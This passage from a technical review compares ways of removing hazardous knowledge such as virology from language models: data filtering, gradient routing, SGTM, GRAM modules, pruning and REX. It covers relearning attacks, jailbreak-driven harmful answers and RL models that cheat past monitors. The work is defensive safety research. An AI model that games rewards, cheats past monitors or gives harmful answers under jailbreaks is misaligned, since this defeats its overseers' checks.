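Filtering also removes the capability for all users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a technique that can produce two models, one of which keeps the capability for trusted users. To offer both versions with filtering, the developer has to train a second model or teach the missing material to a copy of the first. Rathi and Radford think teaching a copy would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Unlike an attacker, the developer would already have the removed text sorted.

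Filters are also hard to evaluate because they require separate training runs. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. As the protein study notes, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. A proper comparison requires training a second model on the unfiltered data, which is affordable for a small experiment but not for a frontier model.

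### What developers say they filter

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from training data by 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work.

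Chen and colleagues are much more specific, but they describe an experiment and don't say that any released Claude model was trained this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal information, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future. A developer's statement that it filters training data for safety is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks a particular dangerous capability, unless the developer also names the subject it filtered out and publishes a relearning test.

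## Training a model so that knowledge collects in parts that can be deleted

Filtering the training data leaves every user with the same model capabilities, and the model still learns normally from any hazardous text the filter misses. A developer can ease both problems by training on all the text but controlling which weights learn from which documents. If most of what the model learns from virology papers collects in one small group of weights, the developer can delete that group from the public version and keep it in the version for vaccine researchers.

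Ordinary training doesn't produce such a group, because it lets virology spread through the whole network.

### Controlling where a model learns

After a model has predicted a text, backpropagation works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a set of masks to backpropagation:

g(v) = Σ α · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

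Here v is a number the network computes on the way to its prediction, the sum runs over the numbers u that it computes directly from v, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to each of these numbers. The developer sets every α and can use different values for different texts. With every α at 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient at that connection, so the text can't change earlier weights through that connection. The masks don't affect the prediction, so the whole network still helps to predict a virology paper even when only a few weights learn from it.

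An early test used a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A decoder that saw only the second half could redraw a 7, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

They then tried to remove a topic from a language model with 28 million parameters. The training data was children's stories, and the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added new neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they reduced the learning rate for the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the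 damage.

When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. Gradient routing resisted about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, once the researchers accounted for the general damage to their model. But when some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after a relearning attack with 64 stories. Gradient routing also weakened the model's performance on the other stories, and routing more text weakened it further.

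A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, showed how rough the early method was. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. A little fine-tuning on web pages repaired most of the general damage. A further attack, very weak because it used only two biology papers, still left a real difference, with the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on web pages.

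### Neurons and attention heads set aside for biology

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). The earlier method blocks gradients as they travel back through the network, which also alters the updates to weights in earlier layers. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

The developer begins by setting aside part of every transformer block for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, using a classifier that can say when it is unsure. For biology, the rules are:

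| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as something else | All except the biology part | All except the biology part |

After training, the developer sets the weights in the biology part to zero. The rule for other subjects prepares the model for this by training the remaining weights to work without that part.

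Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, as labeled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier, made up 3.7% of the text. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained both filtered models for as long as the others, using more text on the remaining subjects to replace the removed articles.

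After the deletion, the SGTM model's loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1% of the computation. The filtered models' loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 4% to 5%. On history, geography and culture, the SGTM model performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 5% less computation (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models did better than the unfiltered model on these subjects because they were trained on more text about them, so the gap between SGTM and filtering was wider than 5%.

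SGTM also weakened the model in neighbouring subjects. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 38% less computation. The equivalent reduction was 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Shilov and colleagues present this middle position as an advantage because the SGTM model forgot more biology than either filtered model, but a hospital that wanted a medical assistant might give more weight to the lost medical knowledge.

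### How much biology it took to relearn biology

The team then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the RMU model needed 13 million.

Every model relearned biology, including the filtered ones. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so an attacker would have needed about two thirds as much biology text as the developer used, compared with about a tenth as much after RMU. Matching the filtered models is close to the best possible result in a relearning test.

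The SGTM model may have looked robust partly because it was a slightly worse model. To check, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general knowledge matched SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter to reach the original loss, but its biology loss fell faster at first, and the two curves met only later. Some of the biology had apparently survived the deletion in a form that was easy to recover.

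In the same experiment, the SGTM model was weak at biology even before the deletion, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the biology part for trusted users. It was only as good at the subject as an unfiltered model trained with 85% less computation. A few neurons and one attention head per block were apparently too little to learn biology well. When the team used 256 neurons and let biology text update some shared weights, the 85% figure fell to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. So there is a trade-off between how well the trusted users' version knows biology and how thoroughly that knowledge is removed from everyone else's.

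### What happens to text without a label

SGTM handles missing labels much better than a filter does, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled papers teaches the designated part of the model to recognise and predict virology. An unlabelled virology paper can update any weight in the model, but the designated part already activates on such text and predicts much of it correctly. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from the paper.

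Cloud and colleagues saw a simple case of this when they routed a single token, "California", to one position in a model's activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed. The effect disappeared in a design called DEMix, which gives each subject its own MLP and uses only one at a time. The forest stories without labels went to the MLP for ordinary stories, so the MLP for forests could not absorb them.

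To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They then measured how strongly new stories would change each group of weights without masking. Spanish stories mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish. But the other weights responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, so the size of the updates explains only part of the effect.

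They also measured leakage, which is how much the remaining weights learn from unlabelled text. In a model with 64 million parameters, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without labels. After the deletion, they compared the model's loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models that had read all the English and a known amount of Spanish. It did as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of Spanish:

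leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, which suggests the method might work better as models grow.

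The figure of 0.7% probably makes the method look better than it is. Deletion can raise the loss just by making all Spanish words very unlikely, which a small adjustment to the output scores would fix. Shilov and colleagues made that adjustment in their other tests but not in this one. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, whereas virology shares most of its words with the rest of biology.

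### Several modules in one model

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that can separate several subjects in one training run, whereas SGTM separates only one. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

GRAM keeps a large "core" MLP in every block and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is a sum:

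h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the core MLP and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch equal to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If the modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, the public would get a model with switches (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a vaccine laboratory would get one with (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations. During training, the labels on the text set the switches, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses a router.

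When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the shared weights, including the core, the attention heads and the embeddings, only with a probability that the developer sets.

The developer trains the shared weights on every batch of general text. On some of these batches, the developer also switches on a module at random and trains it too, so that the shared weights learn to work both with and without a module. When Roland and colleagues never switched on a module during general text in a small model, the model scored 0.98 on general text with the modules deleted but 0.87 with one switched on. When they switched one on for every batch of general text, the shared weights came to rely on the modules, and the score with the modules deleted dropped to 0.79.

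After training, the developer can delete a module without training the model further, either by setting its switch to 0 or by removing its weights before publishing the model.

### Measuring a loss in training time

The scores in these experiments are compute ratios, because a raw loss is hard to interpret. Reducing the loss from 5 to 4 takes far less training than reducing it from 3 to 2, and some subjects are harder to predict than others. A compute ratio converts the loss into training time. Roland and colleagues train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit a curve L(s) that gives the loss after s steps, and run it backwards to find the step at which the baseline reached a given loss ℓ:

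compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final ℓ of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module has a loss of 3.2 on virology papers. If the baseline reached that loss at step 6,000, the model scores 0.6. A model that matches the finished baseline's loss scores 1, and one with a lower loss scores more than 1.

A score of 0.6 is most useful when compared with a filtered model's score. It isn't the share of virology that the model has learned, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which any model can learn from other text. Even a model trained without virology papers will therefore score well above 0.

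### From children's stories to virology

The first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data. Four of these models were each trained with one of the four topics included, and the fifth with none. They also tested MaxEnt, which unlearns by flattening the model's predictions. The relearning attack fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each deleted topic.

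| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics deleted | Deleted topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM stayed within about 0.02 of filtering in every column and used one training run instead of five. The attack almost completely reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. Given a story opening in which a boy named Samuel hears a whirring sound before dawn, the GRAM model with its alien module continued with a small alien in the yard. Without the module, the model had Samuel look out and see tiny robots working in the fields.

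The second test, which was closer to the real problem, used a model with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The model was also trained on about 40 million tokens in each of four specialised domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that represented specialised code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

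With its virology module switched on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology, close to the baseline. Deleting modules lowered its scores on the missing domains to about the level of filtered models, both before and after a relearning attack, while its general ability stayed near the baseline. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect here too. In single sentences, Roland and colleagues found that deletion mainly hurt the prediction of specialist words, such as "fission" in a sentence on nuclear physics, and did not affect the grammar.

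They could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, the model's score in the module's domain rose smoothly and its general score didn't change. A developer could in principle give a university a model with more virology knowledge than the public version and less than a vetted laboratory's, although partial knowledge of viruses might be hard to certify.

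### When half the labels are missing

In an experiment relevant to developers with imperfect classifiers, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data for a model with 400 million parameters. The filter could drop only the labelled virology papers, so the filtered model trained on the unlabelled ones as if they were general text. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it.

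With all its modules deleted, the GRAM model scored 0.60 on the four domains, while the filtered model scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. GRAM's advantage on the four domains probably comes from absorption, although Roland and colleagues say they haven't investigated this directly. To get good results, they had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size. They scored only the version with every module deleted, so a developer would still need to know how well such small modules work for the researchers who are meant to have them.

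In this experiment, labels were removed from papers at random, but a real classifier misses certain kinds of document, such as virology in another language or a farming manual with a few dangerous paragraphs. If no labelled example looks like these, the virology module may never learn to respond to them, and absorption would be weaker. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) begins to address this problem by applying gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters after their initial training. It used monitors that consistently missed some kinds of cheating, yet largely removed those kinds too. However, cheating is a habit with a common purpose, and facts about viruses may not be linked in the same way.

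### Seven sizes of model

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained the larger models on proportionately more text. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, their scores on deleted domains fell further behind the baseline, while their general scores stayed near it. This is probably because a small baseline model learns mostly general English from a virology paper. A large one already knows general English and learns more of the virology, which a model trained without those papers can't learn elsewhere.

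The trend is encouraging, but it is measured against a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lose. Absolute ability is what matters to someone who wants help with a virus, even if an unrestricted version would be better still.

The results after relearning need even more care, because the attack used about half a million tokens per domain at every size from 50 million parameters upwards, while the amount of text in each domain grew with the model. The attacker had the equivalent of about 22% of the virology text in the training data for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. As the paper acknowledges, this was bound to make the larger models look more resistant. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.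 At 5 billion parameters, the researchers changed how they combined gradients, which raised GRAM's virology score when the module was on.

For the 800-million-parameter model, half a million tokens is only 1.3% of the text in one domain. The attacker could go over this sample up to 200 times, but Roland and colleagues describe it as a model of a limited adversary. The test measures how much of the capability an attacker can recover with a little text, whereas the Wikipedia experiment on SGTM measured how much text it would take to restore the whole capability.

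### How isolated the virology really was

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simple description of GRAM, in which training on virology text updates only the virology module and the general weights stay frozen. In the 800-million-parameter test, however, the general weights were frozen for only half of the virology batches and learned from the other half as they did from web pages.

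To help the modules learn, the researchers repeated the virology, cybersecurity and nuclear papers so that the model trained on them three times as often as the baseline did. The shared weights were updated on half of those exposures, so they received roughly 50% more updates on virology than an ordinary model's weights would. Roland and colleagues now think the repetition was unnecessary and that it compensated for the way they had combined gradients.

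The deletion still worked, which is good evidence for absorption. The virology module was active during every one of those updates, so it had presumably already learned most of what there was to learn. But the developer can't give the assurance that filtering allows, which is that the model's weights never learned from any document the filter caught. With GRAM at these settings, every remaining weight may have learned from virology papers, and the claim that little of that knowledge remains depends entirely on tests.

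A developer could freeze the shared weights on every labelled virology batch, which would bring the argument much closer to the one for filtering. The story experiments give an idea of the price:

| Share of sensitive batches from which shared weights learn | General stories | Topics kept | Topics deleted | Deleted topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
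| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If the shared weights learn from everything, the model is better at everything, but the attack recovers nearly all of a deleted topic. Roland and colleagues recommend a setting between 30% and 50%. For bioweapons knowledge, a cautious developer might reasonably choose 0% and accept a weaker model.

### A simpler rival

Developers already have a common way to add a removable skill to a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a trained weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

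W′ = W + BA

Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each sensitive domain. Removing the virology adapter restores exactly the model that existed before training on virology papers. In the 800-million-parameter model, one MLP matrix measures 1,600 by 6,400 and holds about 10.2 million numbers. An adapter for that matrix holds about 1 million when the shorter side of both B and A is 128.

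The adapters did about as well as GRAM in the main test and took the same compute to train. In one comparison, at 200 million parameters, they removed more knowledge, scoring 0.61 on deleted domains against 0.69 for GRAM, but they also did worse on the domains they kept. A developer who has good labels and needs only one sensitive domain at a time has a strong reason to prefer the adapters, because deletion is exact and the method is already familiar.

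GRAM did better than LoRA adapters in two situations. When the researchers switched on all four GRAM modules, virology performance held steady, whereas adding up four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. The researchers don't yet know why. The adapters also scored 0.85 in the test with half the labels, the same as filtering, because the general model had learned from the unlabelled papers before the researchers froze it.

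The main test also suited LoRA. Each domain had little text and the model trained on it only briefly, so a small adapter could hold what it needed to learn. Roland and colleagues expect adapters may fall behind with more data. The shape of the add-on seems to matter little. When they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, or trained small MLPs the way they had trained the adapters, the results depended on the training procedure.

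### Deleting a single article

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used a related design on a much finer scale. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, any of which they could then remove. Six million separate modules would be far too many, so each layer instead has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title seeds a random choice of 100 sinks, and the same 100 turn on every time the model reads that article. Two articles share only 1.25 of these sinks on average.

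The shared neurons are not frozen, so a fact that appears in only one article still reaches them, but updates from millions of other articles keep disturbing it there. The article's sinks get much less interference and learn the fact first, after which training does little to reinforce it in the shared neurons. Facts repeated across many articles collect in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, the developer never activates its combination of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Neither model could supply facts found only in that article, but both could supply those that also appeared elsewhere in the training data. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, removal withstood a relearning attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

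This approach suits a publisher who wants one article removed. It suits virology less well, because the model is designed to keep whatever several sources share, and most of the important knowledge in virology appears in more than one paper. A developer could treat all the virology papers as a single source, as the team did with the Harry Potter books, but the general weights would still learn from every paper. GRAM can limit how often that happens, a difference that Roland and colleagues consider potentially important.

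### Between the experiments and a product

The GRAM and SGTM results all measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction loss usually tracks ability fairly well, but nobody asked these models to plan an experiment or find a security hole, and most were too small to do either. A model that predicts virology papers badly might still give useful advice on one dangerous step.

The experiments also stop before the next stage of making a commercial model, when developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen the separation or weaken it. If the virology module is on during that training, the shared weights could learn to depend on it. If the module is off, the version for vaccine researchers may behave unpredictably once the module is switched on. Keeping track of which weights may learn from which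 batch would also complicate a training system that is already hard to run.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. In the 800-million-parameter test, the researchers separated whole fields and gave every text in a dataset the same label. The test is therefore weak evidence of how GRAM would handle a harder case, such as separating the biology of vaccine design from the biology of making a virus spread.

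A developer must also decide to use SGTM or GRAM before training begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that both methods keep knowledge out of the other weights while the model first learns it, so they don't help with a model in which that knowledge has already spread.

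## Deleting parts of a model that has already been trained

Most developers who want to remove virology already have a trained model, and training a new one with SGTM or GRAM would cost at least as much as the first. A cheaper approach is to find the neurons, attention heads or experts that hold knowledge of virology and set their weights to zero. This seldom removes virology alone, because the parts that matter most for it usually matter for other things too. The most developed attempt so far, a method called REX, first rearranges the model to create a part that can be cut out.

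### Looking for the parts that hold a subject

Researchers usually decide what to cut by comparing how the model processes two sets of text. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) scored each neuron by its importance for unwanted text relative to ordinary text, then deleted the highest-scoring neurons. Cutting MLP neurons was more selective than cutting neurons in the attention heads. The paper also suggested that deletion was more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour instead of suppressing it.

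Later experiments make that look optimistic. Some neurons support nearly everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that a model with 72 billion parameters broke down completely when researchers masked three of its 1.1 billion neurons. A developer could avoid those three, but removing neurons that seem specific to one task can be just as damaging. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), models lost all accuracy on a task and often wrote nonsense after researchers removed about 10% of their neurons, starting with those most specific to that task.

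Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, made much finer cuts by choosing individual weights. Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss L on a given answer by roughly

ΔL ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W

Researchers calculated how much deleting each weight would raise the loss on harmful answers from jailbroken models. They selected the weights with the largest effect, except those that were important for ordinary instructions. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, with limited damage to other abilities. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing.

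Deleting weights can suppress a capability without removing it, as it did here. The altered models could still explain why a request was dangerous, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that they had disrupted the production of such answers and left most of the knowledge in place. When they tried the same technique on factual knowledge, using trivia questions, they couldn't isolate that knowledge. As accuracy on trivia fell, an unrelated ability fell roughly in step. In this respect, knowledge of virology is probably more like trivia than like a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

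Checking whether a search has found the right weights is also hard, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) cites earlier work in which successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that such searches had picked. It addresses the problem with a test model in which researchers choose where the facts will be stored before training the model on them.

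### Experts that share their subjects

The experts in mixture-of-experts models don't correspond to subjects, although these models seem more promising because they already consist of separable parts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts three such models used for nine fields, from mathematics to law. In the layers they list, two to five experts took 30% to 70% of the routing weight across fields, while specialist terms were spread over many others. In the three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite they highlight, suppressing the dominant experts in just one layer cut the model's accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

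Removing less heavily used experts does less harm but is also less effective. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) asked models the same factual question in many languages to find experts that were more active when the model answered correctly. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts stopped the model from answering correctly in just over 40% of cases. The models could answer these questions in only some languages to begin with, so a well-established fact would probably be harder to remove.

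Differences between subjects do appear at a finer scale, in the neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked these neurons by how much they contributed on text about medicine, code and other subjects. Among the top 6.25% of neurons, two samples on the same subject shared 58% to 74%, compared with 15% to 24% for samples on different subjects. On average, only 28% to 40% of a subject's top neurons were exclusive to it. In Qwen3.5, about 14% of the experts held 83% of those exclusive neurons, but the same experts also worked on other subjects. Deleting those experts would remove a good deal of the model's ability in the subject, along with much else.

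### Cutting directions instead of components

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, respond to this problem by no longer cutting whole components. They train a LoRA adapter so thin that what it adds to each weight matrix W can act along only two directions. Instead of teaching the model a skill, the training reduces the gap

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

until, for example, the model finds "bonjour" and "adios" equally likely as French for "hello". Extra penalties keep the change small and limit its effect on general text.

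SCALPEL's advantage over cutting components was clearest on a test of following who gives what to whom, in sentences such as "Alice gave a book to". Fu and colleagues compared it with eight methods that find the ten most important components and add noise to them. The most effective of these lowered accuracy on the test by 38 points, but the model's overall score across 24 kinds of task fell from 50% to 4%. SCALPEL lowered accuracy on the test by 43 points and left the overall score at 49%.

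Deleting parts of a one-billion-parameter model to remove each of 24 tasks in turn lowered average accuracy on the targeted task from 67.5% to 41.6%, and the overall score from 49.7% to 47.2%. The effect varied widely by task. Targeting common sense lowered accuracy on that task by 38.5 points and the overall score by nearly 12. Targeting world knowledge, the task closest to virology, lowered its accuracy by only 10.5 points, which is about four questions on such a small test. Spatial reasoning improved slightly when it was the target.

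The arithmetic score fell from 100% to 0%. The test checks whether the model gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so a model with no arithmetic ability should score about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the edit reversed the model's preference rather than removing the ability, because a model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to get them all wrong.

SCALPEL also doesn't delete anything. It adds an adapter to the original matrix W, and anyone who has the adapter can subtract it to recover W. Fu and colleagues designed the method mainly to study how models organise their abilities, and they report no relearning test.

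### Making something to delete

Another option is to separate the subjects before deleting parts of the model, and some evidence suggests this should help. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning algorithms on the same data and varied only the model. All three gave better results on models where the forget set and the retain set were less entangled.

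Jin and colleagues developed REX (relocating into removable experts) to do this in finished mixture-of-experts models. They start by running hazardous text and general text through the model and counting how often the router picks each expert. The score for expert i is the difference between the two frequencies:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

The method copies the eight highest-scoring experts in every layer. Without the subtraction, it would mostly copy experts that are active on all text. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, so it gains 320 experts on top of its original 10,240. The method also shrinks the weights of the experts it copied to between 30% and 70% of their former size. At full strength, these original experts would draw hazardous text away from the copies, but setting their weights to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

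The second step is a short period of training that uses gradient masking, as in SGTM. All text can update the router, but only hazardous text can update the copies and only general text can update the original experts. Everything else, including the attention heads, stays frozen. The copies are switched off while the model processes general text. Two further penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. The copies' share of the routing weight on biology text rose during this training from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model.

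"Relocating" overstates what happened in some of these experiments. In four of the six, including the one with Qwen3.5 and biology, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the copies to zero, so the hazardous text trained only the router and the copies kept whatever they had inherited. The knowledge faded from the original experts more than it moved to the copies, because the researchers had weakened the original experts and were retraining them on general text.

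The third step is to delete the copies from the model. Some knowledge of the subject remains in the original experts and the frozen parts, so the fourth step is a light pass of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. This pass changes only the remaining experts in three early layers. A developer who has saved the copies can restore them for vetted users.

### What deletion did and what RMU did

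Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, three open-weight models with about 26 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives scores on the biology questions in WMDP. The last row gives the scores after the same RMU pass on the original model, without any copying or deleting.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
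| After training, copies still in place | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

Deletion alone achieved only part of the drop in scores. On Intern-S2 it lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU lowered it further. On Gemma 4 it lowered the score by only 6 points, and by only 1.5 on the cybersecurity questions. RMU alone can produce most of the final drop, and on Intern-S2 it came within four points of the full method. With both steps, the cybersecurity scores fell from 51–59% to 26–29%, close to guessing, but Gemma 4 also lost 18 points on GSM8K mathematics problems.

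The paper's main result is that deleting the copies lowers Qwen3.5's score by 48.4 points. After the RMU pass, the model scored 32.4% without the copies and 80.8% once the researchers put them back. They conclude that the copies hold the knowledge. But before the RMU pass, deleting the copies lowered the score by only 18.9 points, so the rest of the model could answer many of the questions without them. The copies probably also give biology text a way around the layers that RMU scrambled.

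In a control experiment on Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues left the copies in place and instead deleted eight random original experts from every layer. Over five attempts, the biology score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before deletion, and MMLU fell by less than a point. The effect of deleting the copies was therefore not just the result of losing 320 experts. This was a fairly easy test to pass, though, because the router had learned to send most biology text to the copies. Deleting the eight experts that biology text used most in the untouched model would have been a harder test.

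With gradient masking alone, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% after deletion, compared with 64.3% for the full training procedure. The additions to gradient masking therefore helped, lowering the score by about four points, though each version appears to have been run only once.

### After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning

REX's main advantage over unlearning appeared when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, after taking out the life-science material. They measured how much of the original reduction remained:

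share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

REX lowered Qwen3.5's score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and the score then rebounded to 42.8%. This means that (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4), or 80%, of the reduction remained. A separately tuned version of RMU, used for comparison, lowered the score to 44.1%, but it rebounded to 78.3%, so only (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1), or 13%, of the reduction remained.

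However, the two models went through different processes. For REX, the researchers put the copies back, fine-tuned the full model, and then deleted the copies. Anything the model learned or recovered about biology during fine-tuning could collect in the copies and be deleted with them. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but an outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies and has no reason to delete anything.

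In one of the paper's experiments on the separate parts of the method, the researchers fine-tuned the model with the copies already gone, which is closer to the outsider's position. The table shows the biology score after fine-tuning, with the share kept in brackets.

| What they fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX with copies, deleted afterwards | 42.8% (80%) | 55.0% (53%) | 41.3% (83%) |
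| REX without copies | 63.0% (40%) | 64.6% (35%) | 55.7% (51%) |
| Separately tuned RMU | 78.3% (13%) | 82.0% (3%) | 60.8% (36%) |

Without the copies, the share kept on Qwen3.5 is half as large. The scores for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 also ended within half a point of where deletion alone had left them, at 62.9% and 64.3%. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the RMU pass but not the deletion. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this pattern, because it stayed well below its score after deletion alone.

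The deletion had a lasting effect. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models that had received only the matching RMU pass, all three ended about 16 points higher than REX without copies. REX therefore improved on unlearning, but it fell far short of removal. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* regained no biology from harmless text, whereas the REX version of Qwen3.5 gained more than 30 points from text with no life science in it. Most of the answers it regained must still have been recoverable from the weights.

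For a developer planning an open-weight release, 40% is a better guide than 80%, and a determined attacker would probably do better. Jin and colleagues report no deliberate relearning test of the public version. They also had no oracle for comparison, since nobody has trained a Qwen3.5 without the hazardous text. They did not fine-tune the public model again after the developer's own fine-tuning and deletion, as its users would.

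### The biology that went with it

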